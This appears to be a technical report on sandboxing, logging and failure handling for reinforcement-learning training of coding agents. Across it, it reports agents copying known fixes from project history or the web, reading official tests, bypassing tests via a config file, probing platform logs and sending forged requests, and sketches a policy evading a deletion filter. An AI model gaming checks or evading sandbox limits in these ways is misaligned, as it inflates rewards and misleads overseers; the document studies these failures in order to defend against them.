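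5. The process moves to the working directory and passes the model's code to Bash, the shell that runs it.
6. Meanwhile, a watchdog in the parent process collects the output. After 10 seconds it kills the entire session, including any jobs the code left in the background.

Because the restrictions are in place before Bash starts, no line of the model's code runs without them. Su and Wen state the intended result as four guarantees about P, the process and all its descendants:

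writes(P) ⊆ W, reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ S, network(P) = ∅, time(P) ≤ T

Here W is the working directory, S the list of system directories and T the time limit. P can write only inside W and read only inside W or S, it has no network access, and it ends by time T. A few invented commands show which part of the sandbox would act:

| Shell code | What acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `sort names.txt > sorted.txt` | Nothing | Runs and writes the file |
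| A recursive deletion of the whole directory | Static filter | Refused before it runs |
| `cp sorted.txt /tmp/` | Landlock | "Permission denied"; later lines still run |
| `curl https://example.com` | Network namespace | "Could not resolve host"; later lines still run |
| `sleep 60` | Watchdog | Stopped after 10 seconds |

An ordinary Linux system would allow the third command, since any user can normally write to `/tmp`. Many programs put temporary files there, so under these rules they fail unless the developers direct them to a folder inside W. The network namespace can also break harmless code. In a new namespace, even the machine's internal connection to itself is initially off, so a script that starts a small web server and tests it locally will fail unless the launcher turns that connection on.

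When the time runs out, the sandbox returns no output, not even what the code had already printed. The four guarantees don't cover memory, disk space or the number of processes, so within this specification only the static filter and the timer protect against a fork bomb. A Linux control group would add a kernel-enforced cap on the number of processes.

### File and socket rules on DSec

Landlock lets a process restrict itself. DSec uses AppArmor, another kernel feature, for which the platform's operators write profiles listing what certain programs may do. Huang and colleagues use these profiles to control which files an agent's processes can read or write and which sockets (endpoints through which programs exchange messages) they can use.

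The profiles apply even to processes that run as root inside the sandbox. This matters on DSec because agents often need root to install software, and the usual Linux file permissions hardly restrict root.

The profiles also protect parts of the platform itself. DSec has a small program inside each sandbox that runs the agent's commands and records their output. Agents had searched this program's logs for leftover answers and tried to send it forged requests, so the profiles now limit access to the logs and sockets.

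Answers can also get into a sandbox before the rollout begins. The agents that build DeepSeek's task environments may leave notes or reference solutions behind. The builders and the agents in training therefore have separate accounts, and the platform removes leftover data from the writable part of the disk before it saves an environment for reuse.

Huang and colleagues say these controls address only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour, such as triggering a kernel bug. Their experiments don't measure how many attempts the controls prevent.

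### Network rules

Su and Wen use the simplest network rule, which is to allow no network access. This suits tasks whose files are all in one directory, but many programming tasks require packages from the internet.

DSec therefore has an allowlist for each sandbox, in which the training software specifies the domains or package services a task may use. In Huang and colleagues' example session, the sandbox can reach PyPI, the main index of Python packages, but not NPM, its JavaScript counterpart, so a command to install a JavaScript package fails.

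The enforcement uses eBPF, which loads small programs into the kernel. Each sandbox has its own filter, which checks the address, port and protocol of the traffic and rejects anything not on the list. The training software can change the list while the sandbox runs, for example to allow downloads during setup and block them when the agent starts work. A packet filter like this can't distinguish between pages on the same server, so a proxy that checks individual requests, like Cursor's, can be more precise.

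DSec also keeps the sandboxes and the training machines on separate networks. All requests from the training software to a sandbox pass through one type of server, which is the only permitted path between the two networks.

Liu and colleagues block all network access from their sandboxes except for a tunnel back to the training software and a package proxy that requires authentication and serves only the sandboxes. The sandboxes can't connect directly to the internet or to the cloud provider's metadata service, which can give out credentials. A test at startup confirms that the metadata service is blocked.

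Programs in the sandbox find the package proxy through ordinary settings. Liu and colleagues stress that these settings only provide a connection and do not restrict access. The model's code can read and change them, so access has to be blocked in the network layer, outside the code's control.

Cutting off the network also breaks some legitimate tasks. Liu and colleagues evaluate their models partly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs with tests that check whether a fix works. The tests for nine of these bugs contact public websites, so they time out in the closed sandbox even if the fix is right. The researchers excluded these nine, along with eight that had other defects. If such a task remained in a training set, every rollout in its group would receive zero reward and the policy would learn nothing from it.

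### Keeping answers out of reach

The bugs in these tasks are real, and developers fixed them long ago. The fix is often on a public website, and it may also be in the sandbox, because programmers keep a project's history together with its code. A policy that finds the fix can copy it and pass every test. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task.

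The containers that Liu and colleagues used for training included each project's complete history, including versions later than the one with the bug. They now delete those later versions before a rollout starts, but they also report a run with a 9-billion-parameter model in which the later versions were still available. The share of rollouts that looked at them rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Liu and colleagues estimate that this behaviour raised average reward by 0.30, on a scale where a correct fix earned 1.

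Comparing rollouts within a group makes such growth likely. Even if only 5% of rollouts look up the fix, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one that does. If the task is too hard for the policy to solve without looking up the fix, only the rollouts that copy it get a positive advantage, so the update makes look-ups more likely in the next batch.

Liu and colleagues also tested a finished model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 60 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, with and without the limits.

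| | History and network open | Both closed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 39 (65%) | 30 (50%) |
| Attempts with a hack | 19 | 0 |
| Found the fix in the project's history | 17 | 0 |
| Fetched source code over the network | 7 | 0 |
| Read the official tests | 13 | 0 |

Some attempts used more than one route, so the last three rows add up to more than 19. With only 60 attempts, chance could explain part of the 15-point difference in score, but it could hardly explain the difference between 19 hacks and none. All 19 hacked attempts were among the 39 successes, which leaves 20 honest ones, but the model solved 30 tasks when it had no way to cheat, so it had apparently copied some fixes that it could have found itself.

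A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, exploited the same loopholes much less often in evaluation. But the model trained in the run where look-ups reached 99% also had 9 billion parameters. A low rate of hacking before or outside training is therefore weak evidence that the limits are unnecessary.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (June 2026) describes a larger audit at Cursor, which built an agent to review evaluation runs on SWE-bench Pro. The audit covered 731 trajectories, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The agent judged that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix, rather than derived it, in 63% of its successful solutions. The model's scores dropped sharply when Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access.

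Liu and colleagues cite the same audit and report that Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model from 74.7% to 54.0%. If Opus had lost every solution that the auditor counted as retrieved, its score would have dropped to about 32%. So here too, the model could evidently solve many of the tasks whose solutions it had looked up.

These were evaluations of finished models, and the 63% depends on another model's judgement of what counts as retrieval. Liu and colleagues, who observed the problem in their own training run, point out that researchers can correct an inflated evaluation score by closing the sandbox and repeating the test, but they have to retrain a policy that has learned to look up answers.

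*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding company Poolside, reports that the score of its Laguna M.1 model on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over one weekend of reinforcement learning, to about 64%. The team suspected a reward hack because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and they soon found and closed the loophole.

The most common route differed between the two audits. In the 60 attempts with Qwen3.8-27B, 17 of the 19 hacks used the project's history. In Liu and colleagues' summary of the Cursor audit, 57% of the hacks used the public web and 9% used the history. Blocking only the network would have left most of the hacks possible in the first audit, as would deleting only the history in the second.

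## What is recorded when an action is blocked

When a sandbox blocks an action, the model needs a tool result to continue the task. The trainer, the software that computes the policy update, needs the exact tokens the model wrote, the probability each token had when the model sampled it, the loss mask and the outcome of the call. The operators of the training run need a log of what the code tried to do, stored where the model's code can't edit it.

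A single transcript shared by the model, the trainer and investigators would work badly for all three. It would normally contain text without token probabilities, so the trainer would have to reconstruct them. A log detailed enough for investigating a blocked file read may also include the location of an answer key, which the model shouldn't see.

### Every call needs a result

Many training runs now use a harness, the software that builds a model's prompts, runs its tools and handles retries when the model works as a product. In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models through two harnesses, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Harnesses usually exchange messages with the model in formats that AI companies designed for finished products, with strict rules about tool results.

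OpenAI's *Function calling* guide requires a developer's software to run every call and return a result with the call's identifier. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has the same requirement and also requires the results to come immediately after the calls, before any other text. A request that breaks this rule returns error 400, the standard web code for a malformed request. Anthropic requires a result even when the tool fails.

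A model can make several calls in one turn, and each needs its own result. *INVALID TOOL RESULTS*, a page from LangChain, a library for building agents, gives an example in which a program returns only one of the required results. OpenAI's API rejects the next request and lists the identifier of the call without a result. A sandbox that blocks a call without returning a result can therefore end the whole rollout, and the failure will look like a software fault.

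The two companies differ in how they mark an error. Anthropic's format has an optional field, `is_error`, which the developer sets to true if the tool failed or the call was invalid:

```json
{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_02",
 "content": "Error: this import is not allowed", "is_error": true}
```

OpenAI's guide describes no such field. The result is normally a string in whatever format the developer prefers, so the error goes in the text:

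```json
{"type": "function_call_output", "call_id": "call_02",
 "output": "Error: this import is not allowed"}
```

### The record, field by field

A full record of a blocked call contains much more than this result. The table shows one for each of the two blocked calls in the counting task, with invented numbers and a time limit of 10 seconds.

| Field | Call 2: forbidden import | Call 3: endless loop |
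|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | Rollout 1, call 2 | Rollout 1, call 3 |
| Raw tokens | 31 token IDs with their log-probabilities; loss mask 1 | 52 token IDs with their log-probabilities; loss mask 1 |
| Parsed arguments | Code that begins `import urllib.request` | Code that contains `while n <= 10000:` |
| Policy version | 412 | 413 |
| Rule that fired | Import allowlist (`urllib`, line 1) | Wall-clock limit (10 s) |
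| Stage | Syntax-tree check, before the code ran | Supervisor, while the code ran |
| Partial side effects | None, because nothing ran | No files changed, no requests sent |
| Exit status | Empty | −9 |
| Resource use | 2 ms in the checker | 10.0 s elapsed, 9.9 s of processor time, 12 MB |
| Text returned | Error: this import is not allowed | Error: time limit exceeded |

The model writes raw tokens, and the checker and sandbox receive the arguments parsed from them. A bug can make the two differ. Song, Bai and colleagues found that parsers that read a tool call while the model is still writing it occasionally cut off a correct call. If the record held only the parsed arguments, such a call would look like the model's mistake. They now collect the whole turn and parse it once.

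Operators who search the log for a forbidden file path should search the parsed arguments. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* warns that the company's models differ in how they escape slashes and non-English characters, so a search of the raw text can miss a match.

The policy version matters because new weights can arrive during a rollout, as they do at Cursor. *Miles v0.1* (2026), RadixArk's description of its training system, defines a group's staleness as the trainer's current version minus the oldest version that generated any part of the group. If the trainer is at version 414 when it uses the rollout above, and no version older than 412 generated the rest of the group, the staleness is 2.

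The stage can change the reward. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* rewards its task-proposing model for Python calls that the sandbox executed, so its count for this rollout would be two, even though the model wrote three calls. In CodeDance, Song and colleagues multiply part of the reward by the share of calls that succeeded. For a correct rollout, that part is

R = d × (successful calls / total calls), with d = σ(4 × (0.5 − group accuracy)) − 0.2

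where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The factor d is larger for tasks that the group mostly fails. With one correct rollout out of four, d is 0.53. If the total includes the refused import, this part of the reward is 0.53 × 1/3 = 0.18, and if it doesn't, 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27.

An empty exit status is different from zero, which normally means success, so software that fills in zero by default would count a refused call as successful. A script that handles the error from a denied request can also exit with zero. Logging software therefore needs to get the rule that blocked the action from whatever enforced it.

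For similar reasons, software shouldn't infer a call's status from the text it returned. A script that analyses a server's error log may print the word "Error" many times and still run correctly.

It is safe to record a blocked call's side effects as "none" only if nothing ran or a check found none. For a stopped call, the sandbox can compare the files before and after and look up the call's network requests. If it did neither, the accurate entry is "unknown".

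Resource use helps to explain a timeout. If a call timed out after ten seconds and used 9.9 seconds of processor time, that suggests slow code or an endless loop. If it used only three seconds of processor time, that suggests the code was waiting, perhaps for a core on a busy machine.

### Choosing the error message

A developer has three main choices for the text that the model receives: nothing, a generic error, or the specific reason.

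Anthropic's format permits a result with no content, but many successful commands also print nothing, such as one that creates a directory. If a blocked command and a successful one leave the same text in the context, the policy gives the same probabilities to its next actions in both cases, so it can't learn to respond to the block. Setting the error field to true on an empty result at least distinguishes the two.

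A generic error such as "failed" lets the policy learn that it should do something different, but the right response depends on the cause:

| What happened | A more useful message | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| The checker refused the call | "Not run. Line 1 imports urllib. Available modules: json, math, re, statistics." | A method that needs only those modules |
| The supervisor stopped the call | "Stopped after 10 seconds. No output. Files from earlier calls are unchanged." | A faster method or less data |
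| The sandbox crashed | "The sandbox failed. The code may have run in part." | Checking what changed, then trying again |

Resending the same code after a crash often works, but resending it after a refusal never does, because the rule blocks it every time. If both failures return the same message and crashes are common, training can reinforce resending as a general habit, and the policy will then waste turns resending forbidden imports. The model can still guess some causes from its own code, since importing a web library is a more likely reason for a refusal than a loop is, but the code won't show whether a server crashed.

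In its guide, Anthropic recommends error messages that specify what went wrong and what the model should try next, such as "Rate limit exceeded. Retry after 60 seconds." Anthropic reports that when a call is invalid, for instance because an argument is missing, Claude corrects it and retries two or three times before giving up. The guide gives no measurements to support this advice, which concerns finished models that no longer learn from the results of their calls.

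According to the troubleshooting guide, Anthropic trains Claude to treat instructions inside tool results as potentially untrusted, because a web page or file could contain an attacker's commands. A message that orders the model to use another module could therefore make it hesitate. The message can convey the same information by stating a fact instead, for example which modules are available.

A specific message can also help a policy get around a weak rule. Suppose a filter blocks a shell command that deletes files, and the message quotes the pattern that matched. In a later rollout, the model deletes the same files with a Python loop that the filter doesn't recognise. If that rollout scores well, the update reinforces the workaround. This risk is much smaller when the kernel enforces the limit, because a model that knows its sandbox has no network connection still can't reach the network.

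Error messages can also leak information. "Permission denied" confirms that a file exists at the path the code tried, so a policy could use refusals to locate the answers. Returning "no such file" would hide the file but put a false statement into the training data. Keeping the answers out of the sandbox avoids both problems.

The trainer also has to distinguish a timeout from a crash. Song, Bai and colleagues quarantine rollouts with explicit sandbox failures, such as a failed start, and list execution timeouts among the infrastructure failures unrelated to the policy. A timeout on an overloaded server is unrelated to the policy, but the policy caused the endless loop in the counting task. A record containing only the word "timeout" would not separate the two, and discarding both can bias what the policy learns.

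### What the trainer needs

*Polar* (2026), which describes training through arbitrary harnesses, lists what the system must keep from each rollout: the prompt context, sampled tokens, loss mask, rewards, record provenance and, where available, token probabilities.

The probabilities have to come from the moment of sampling. The software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them use different numerical methods, so they can give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Song, Bai and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each token's loss by

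w = min(p_trainer / p_sampled, c)

where p_sampled is the recorded probability, p_trainer is the one the trainer computes before the update, and c is a cap. The ratio is normally close to 1. If it is far from 1 for many tokens, the trainer may be looking at a different history from the one the model had, so the recorded probabilities can also reveal an altered record.

### When the history changes

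Suppose that after the refused import, the model writes "Since I can't look this up, I'll count them" and then the loop. The word "Since" might have had a probability of 0.60 after the error message, but only 0.01 directly after the successful first call. If someone tidies the data by deleting the refused call and its error, the trainer evaluates "Since" as if it came directly after the first call. The rollout's advantage is positive (1.73), so the update makes the model more likely to mention a failed look-up when there was none.

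The correction above would not fix this. It would give the word a weight of 0.01 / 0.60 = 0.017, so the model would learn the false lesson only weakly, but it would also learn almost nothing from how it recovered.

Deleting a turn from the training data leaves the context of the remaining tokens unchanged if that turn was not in the prompts for those tokens. When OpenClaw receives a malformed tool call, it has the model generate the response again, and later prompts continue from the new attempt. Song, Bai and colleagues remove the abandoned attempts from the training data, so the policy gets no direct penalty for the malformed calls.

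A substituted command is harder to handle. Suppose the harness cuts a request for 5,000 rows to 100, as in the earlier example, and also changes the number in the conversation history. The loss on the call must still use "5000", the number the model wrote, but the model generated its later tokens from a history containing "100". No single token sequence is therefore correct for both the call and the later tokens.

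Harnesses often make smaller changes of this kind without anyone intending them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, describe three causes:

- Chat templates, which turn a list of messages into one text, can format an old message differently when they process the whole conversation again. Qwen's template can remove a marker for the start of the model's reasoning.
- Converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens. A model may write "having" as "h" and "aving", and the tokeniser may later split the same word into "hav" and "ing".
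- Software that handles tool calls may repair their syntax or rewrite them with different spacing.

Some training systems put the originally sampled tokens back into the history before training. He and colleagues object that this can change the prompt of the following response. If the model sampled "h" and "aving" but read "hav" and "ing" in its next prompt, restoring the sampled tokens means training the next response on a prompt the model didn't have.

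The objection doesn't apply if the original tokens are already in the model's context when it generates its next response. The system in *ProRL Agent* (2026) sends the token IDs of earlier responses straight back to the model and tokenises only new messages, such as tool results. Miles has a session server between the agent and the model that keeps the conversation history and controls how it is tokenised. Song, Bai and colleagues also train only on the originally sampled tokens and give the harness a separate text version. This is exact as long as the model receives those same tokens at its next turn, rather than the harness's edited text.

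He and colleagues chose a different method for their own system. It joins two calls into one training sequence only if the second prompt begins with exactly the tokens of the first prompt and response. Otherwise it starts a new sequence. Each response then keeps its true prompt, but the trainer has to process some shared history more than once. When they trained a coding agent, only 36% of rollouts stayed in one piece, and the average rollout became 2.4 sequences. (Summaries of long conversations and helper agents also cause splits.)

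These splits can distort the group comparison. In the counting task, rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 gave advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. If the successful rollout splits into three sequences and the software treats each as a separate attempt, the rewards become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and the advantages become 1 and −1, although the model behaved no differently. He and colleagues therefore compute advantages per rollout, which requires a rollout identifier in every record. They report that two of the four other frameworks they examined compute advantages per sequence.

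### How much re-tokenising matters

In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) measured how much one policy update changes when the same text is represented by different tokens. Starting from the same weights, they computed one update on the sampled tokens and another on the same rollouts with some tokens split in two. They divided the distance between these updates by the distance to an update from a different batch of eight rollouts. For a model with half a billion parameters doing three-digit addition, splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as changing the whole batch.

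In practice, re-tokenising changes far fewer tokens. Dong and Qin decoded and re-encoded real rollouts from four models. In any one setting, this changed at most 5.2% of the rollouts and 0.08% of the tokens.

They also trained 18 pairs of models on school mathematics problems. In each pair, one model was trained on the original tokens and the other with a tenth of the tokens split, which is 125 times the highest rate in the audit. The model trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs, and its average lead across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8). Re-tokenising at realistic rates would therefore probably do little harm on tasks like these.

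Another risk is that software can change the text of a tool call when it parses the call and writes it out again. Dong and Qin tested this on nine constructed cases, and the text changed in all nine. Reapplying a chat template changed the text in four of six cases. They didn't measure how much such changes affect a training update, and nine constructed cases can't show how often the changes happen in a real run.

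The boundary between the model's text and a tool result was much less of a problem. In worked solutions with calculator results, tokenising the two parts together instead of separately changed the tokens at 19 of 8,564 boundaries. In all 19, an equals sign at the end of the model's text merged with a decimal point or minus sign at the start of the result.

### A log the agent cannot edit

The operators' log has to be outside the sandbox. Song, Bai and colleagues run the harness and the task files together in a temporary sandbox and destroy it after the rollout, so a log kept only there would disappear with it. An agent might also be able to reach a log inside the sandbox, and agents on DeepSeek's platform have searched a program's logs for answers and tried to send it forged requests.

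If the reward depends on the log, the model also has an incentive to tamper with it. CodeDance, for example, penalizes failed code, so a script that could change its own status from failed to successful would avoid the penalty, and the training update would make similar scripts more likely. A supervisor outside the sandbox should assign the call identifiers and write the log entries, and the model's code should have no permission to change either.

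Song, Bai and colleagues route every request to the model through a proxy, which records the input tokens, the generated tokens and their probabilities, whatever the harness does. But a proxy in that position can't record what happens inside a tool call. If a script catches the error from a denied network request and prints 0, the proxy's record shows a normal call that returned 0. The network filter therefore has to record the denial, with an identifier or a time that links it to the call.

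Some entries also arrive late, because harnesses can keep working in the background after a request has ended. Song, Bai and colleagues wait, up to a time limit, until the number of records has stopped changing and none are pending. Without that wait, the last blocked call of a rollout could be missing from the record.

Operators also need to know what data never reached the trainer. At every training step, *Miles v0.1* reports how many groups it dropped because generation was abandoned, for example after a timeout, and how many it dropped because the weights that generated them were too old. A sudden rise in the first number could mean that servers are failing or that the policy has started to write code that never finishes. Operators need the records of individual calls to find out which.

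## The order of checks between a tool call and a policy update

Even a complete record is of little use if the trainer gets it too late. Between a tool call and a policy update, software has to check the sandbox, the call, the result and the reward, and each check relies on the ones before it. In the following sequence, steps 2 to 5 repeat for every tool call, while steps 6 and 7 happen once per rollout:

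1. Confirm that the limits are active. The training software tests each new sandbox before the model's code runs in it. A later test may find that calls have already run without limits.
2. Parse the call. The parser turns the model's tokens into a tool name and arguments. If the permission check comes before parsing, it may approve a different command from the one that runs.
3. Check permission. A rule refuses a forbidden call while there is still nothing to undo. Once the call has run, a refusal only changes the text the model receives.
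4. Run the call under the limits. They have to apply from the first instruction, because a process that opened a file before the file rules took effect can usually go on reading it.
5. Capture the result. The supervisor saves the output, exit status, resource use and denied operations before it deletes the sandbox and the evidence with it.
6. Decide who caused any failure. If this comes after scoring, a server crash already has a reward of zero.
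7. Score the rollout. If a reward arrives after the software has averaged the group, every advantage in that group is wrong.
8. Compute the group statistics. A trainer that starts updating with part of a group compares those rollouts only with the others that finished early.
9. Update the policy. This has to come last because the trainer can't take one rollout's influence back out of the weights.

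### What a late limit can't repair

Suppose a task is to count the matching pairs of records in a large file, and the developers intend to cap memory at 1 GB, but the cap is missing on one machine. On that machine, the policy writes a script that holds every pair in memory at once, uses 40 GB, and gets the right answer. If the other three rollouts in the group fail, this one gets an advantage of 1.73, and the update makes the method more likely. The kernel would have killed the script if the cap had been in place, so the policy is rewarded for a method that should not have been available.

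A supervisor that reads the script's peak memory after the script ends can detect the violation and, until step 9, prevent damage to the training data by keeping the rollout out of the update. But the 40 GB came from a shared machine, and the kernel may have killed processes in other sandboxes to free it. Detecting the violation doesn't undo side effects such as killed processes, deleted files or sent requests, which are permanent as soon as the call runs.

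The policy is supposed to learn how to earn reward under the set of limits L that the developers intended, so each tool result y should come from the distribution P(y | sandbox state, call, L). If the sandbox applied other limits, the reward measures success in a different environment. An allowed call's result is therefore valid training data only if the call ran under L. If a limit was missing, the developers can sometimes use a measurement to establish that it would not have changed the result. For example, a 1 GB memory cap would not have affected a script that used 12 MB, but the developers can only know this if they recorded the memory use.

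A reward of zero would also be wrong for the 40 GB rollout. Under the cap, the model would have received an error and might then have found a better method, so quarantine is safer. If the model's own code had removed the cap, a zero would be appropriate, because the violation would be the policy's behaviour.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines, has two memory settings that are easy to confuse. The request helps Kubernetes choose a machine for the container, and only the limit caps the memory the container can use. Liu and colleagues request 0.5 GiB for each sandbox and set the limit at 16 GiB, so mistaking the request for the cap would understate the maximum memory by a factor of 32.

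### Testing the limits at startup

A limit set in a configuration file may not be enforced. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. Each sandbox is a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. In one live check, all six pods labelled as having no outbound network access reached the internet. The label had no effect by itself, because only a patched version of the software that creates pods installed the blocking rules. That software now rejects the label unless it also installs the rules.

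A startup test should attempt something the sandbox ought to block. To test network restrictions, it can try to connect to a forbidden address and end the rollout if the connection succeeds. Liu and colleagues use this method to check that the cloud provider's metadata service is unreachable. The connection can also fail for another reason, such as a network outage, so it helps to confirm that an allowed address is reachable. A throwaway process can test a memory cap by trying to use slightly more memory than the cap allows.

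Sandman runs its probe inside the pod that will grade a rollout, before the grading starts. The probe compares these settings with the ones declared for the task:

- outbound network access
- which processor cores the code may use, and how much processor time
- the memory limit and the time limit
- the user account
- the time zone and the seed that Python uses for hashing

The last two are included because they can change a program's output. A setting that nobody declared, or that the probe can't read, counts as unverified, which is more accurate than counting it as passed.

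In pods that the model's code uses, separate containers install the network rules before the main container starts, and the main container can't change those rules. The median time to create a sandbox was 3.7 seconds with rules for both incoming and outgoing traffic and 2.2 seconds without them, a small difference for a rollout that lasts several minutes.

A startup test can't detect anything that happens after it runs. If the model's code runs as root, as it does in Sandman, developers should either place the limits where root in the sandbox can't change them or repeat the test at the end of the rollout.

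### Checking the command that will run

The permission check has to read exactly what the sandbox will receive. Liu and colleagues wrote 13 turns for the model Qwen3.5, each with one formatting error, and passed them through four public training frameworks. Every framework still executed most of the turns it could be tested on, from 8 of 13 to 10 of 13.

Some of the repairs changed what the call did. One malformed call contained the command parameter twice, first with `ls`, which lists files, and then with a command that deletes the build folder. Every public parser for this call format kept the second value, so the deletion ran. A checker that read the first value would have approved the call as a harmless listing.

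Checking the parsed call prevents this mismatch but doesn't show whether the original was malformed. Liu and colleagues' reward rule at first checked only parsed calls and let 6 of the 13 turns through. After they added a check of the raw tokens, each of the 13 ended its rollout with a reward of zero.

Capturing the result can go wrong too. The small program that runs commands inside a Sandman pod sends each exit status back in a short message. An earlier version could report a failed command as successful if the message arrived in two parts, and no later step can correct a wrong status once the supervisor has saved it. The current version accepts only complete messages, but the 122 production runs used the earlier one, and their records don't show how often the error occurred.

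### Deciding who caused a failure

An infrastructure failure can look like an ordinary tool result. In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) injected an out-of-memory error into a coding task. The model mistook it for a memory problem in the program it was fixing and changed its next action, so the real bug stayed hidden. Faults injected with a probability of only 0.5% affected about 9% of rollouts, because each rollout has many steps. If possible, the software should identify such failures before the error text reaches the model, because every later action depends on that text.

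Pu and colleagues make the distinction in CANOPY, their training method. They used it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated everyday apps by writing Python. The model's code can cause almost every kind of failure that a faulty server can, so the type of error alone doesn't settle who is responsible. Their rule depends on the cause:

| What ended the rollout | Cause | Treatment |
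|---|---|---|
| The policy's endless loop ran into a limit | Policy | Reward 0 |
| The rollout's own code used up its memory | Policy | Reward 0 |
| The rollout's requests corrupted only its own state | Policy | Reward 0 |
| The kernel killed the rollout's server process because another rollout used too much memory | Infrastructure | Quarantine |
| The server process crashed or stopped responding | Infrastructure | Quarantine |
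| Corrupted state spread from one rollout to another | Infrastructure | Quarantine |

The quarantined rollouts form a set F, and the training software minimises the loss

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_{i∉F} Σₜ Mᵢₜ [ −Sᵢₜ + β Dᵢₜ ], where N = Σ_{i∉F} Σₜ Mᵢₜ

The term Sᵢₜ contains the rollout's advantage, Mᵢₜ is the loss mask, and Dᵢₜ is a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the starting model. A quarantined rollout is missing from the sum and from the token count N. It is also missing from the advantages of the other rollouts in its group:

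Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean{rⱼ : j ∉ F}) / std{rⱼ : j ∉ F}

This last exclusion only works if quarantine comes before the group statistics. Suppose three of four rollouts solve a task and a server crash ends the fourth:

| Treatment of the crashed rollout | Advantage of each success | Advantage of the crashed rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Scored zero | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Scored zero, then left out of the loss | 0.58 | No contribution |
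| Quarantined before the group statistics | 0 | No contribution |

Scoring the crash as zero strongly discourages whatever the model wrote before the server failed. Leaving the crash out of the loss afterwards removes that effect, but the three successes still get a positive advantage from a failure that the policy didn't cause. If the crash is quarantined before advantages are computed, the policy learns nothing from the group, which is correct because it solved the task every time it had a working sandbox.

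### Errors in both directions

Pu and colleagues call their attribution a heuristic because they know of no exact method when the model's code runs among the environment's own processes. The heuristic can fail in two ways.

If the policy causes a failure that is wrongly attributed to the server, the group's mean reward can end up too high. Suppose four rollouts use a careful method and three succeed. Four others use a memory-hungry method, and two succeed while two crash the server. The careful method is better, by 75% to 50%. If the crashes count as zero, the mean reward is 0.625. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages sum to 0.5 for the careful rollouts and −0.5 for the memory-hungry ones. If the software instead quarantines the two crashes and leaves them out of the mean, the mean rises to 0.83. The sums become −0.33 for the careful method and 0.33 for the memory-hungry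 one, so the update favours the method that crashes servers.

If a server failure is attributed to the policy, a possibly correct rollout gets a zero. Pu and colleagues describe this error as conservative because it never rewards a bad method. It can still discourage a good one, especially one that runs for a long time and is therefore more likely to encounter a fault. The penalty also depends on the reward scheme. In their separate run on software bugs, a crash or timeout earned −0.2, less than the zero for a patch that failed its tests.

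Some evidence suggests that reliable infrastructure matters a great deal. Similar runs levelled off at about 47% of AppWorld tasks before Pu and colleagues stabilised their servers, and comparable runs reached 73–74% afterwards. But the change included better isolation, automatic repair and quarantine, and they can't separate the effects. They also didn't log how many rollouts they quarantined, so the size of any bias from excluding them is unknown.

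Liu and colleagues counted sandbox errors. In one run, 174 of 138,624 rollouts (0.13%) ended in an error that retries didn't fix. In another, which tested a different prompt and tools, 4,123 of 53,624 did (7.7%). If errors occurred independently across rollouts, about 1% of groups of eight would contain one at the lower rate, so the attribution rule would hardly matter. At the higher rate, 47% of groups would contain one, so the rule would affect nearly half of the comparisons from which the policy learns. These counts don't show what caused the errors.

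Like CANOPY, ClawGym II (Song, Bai and colleagues) quarantines explicit sandbox failures before computing the group statistics, but it identifies them by their visible form, such as an HTTP error. This is easier to implement than tracing the cause, though a policy whose code overloads its sandbox could presumably produce HTTP errors too.

They also discard a rollout if its recorded model calls split into too many branches, which usually means that the model repeated itself or kept failing to produce a usable response. This keeps corrupted data out of the update, but it may also leave the policy unpenalized for its own behaviour, which is the same error as attributing a crash to the server when the policy caused it.

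Another approach is to allow a third verdict, "unjudged", for cases where pass or fail is uncertain. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*, where an AI agent managed the training of iCoder-27B, a model that writes chip designs and code for graphics processors. People fixed the rules for checking solutions, and the agent was not allowed to weaken them. False verdicts still appeared during reinforcement learning and were among the problems that led the agent to revise which rollouts could earn a reward.

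The third verdict distinguishes rollouts that have no score from those that scored badly. Software that stores every reward as a number, with zero as the default, would count each unjudged rollout as a failure when computing the mean.

### Grading in a separate sandbox

At the end of a rollout, the sandbox contains everything the model's code left behind, such as background processes and altered packages. If the tests run there, any of these can change the reward. In Sandman's software-engineering tasks, the trainer instead extracts a patch (a list of the changes to the project's code), applies it in a separate pod created from the same image, and runs the tests there.

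The patch leaves out test configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. Liu and colleagues withhold the program that runs the tests until the rollout ends.

A separate grading pod also has to meet the intended conditions. Yan and colleagues graded the reference solutions to 500 real bugs under several conditions, and the verdicts on 15 solutions varied. Eleven of those verdicts changed when the pod had no outbound network access. A policy that wrote one of these 15 solutions would receive a different reward depending on the pod's settings.

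Before training, the researchers test each task with two known patches. Under the settings of the planned run, the reference solution has to pass and an empty patch has to fail. They rejected two tasks on which the empty patch passed, because a policy could have earned the full reward there without changing anything. The test takes between 0.06 and 0.14 pod-hours per task.

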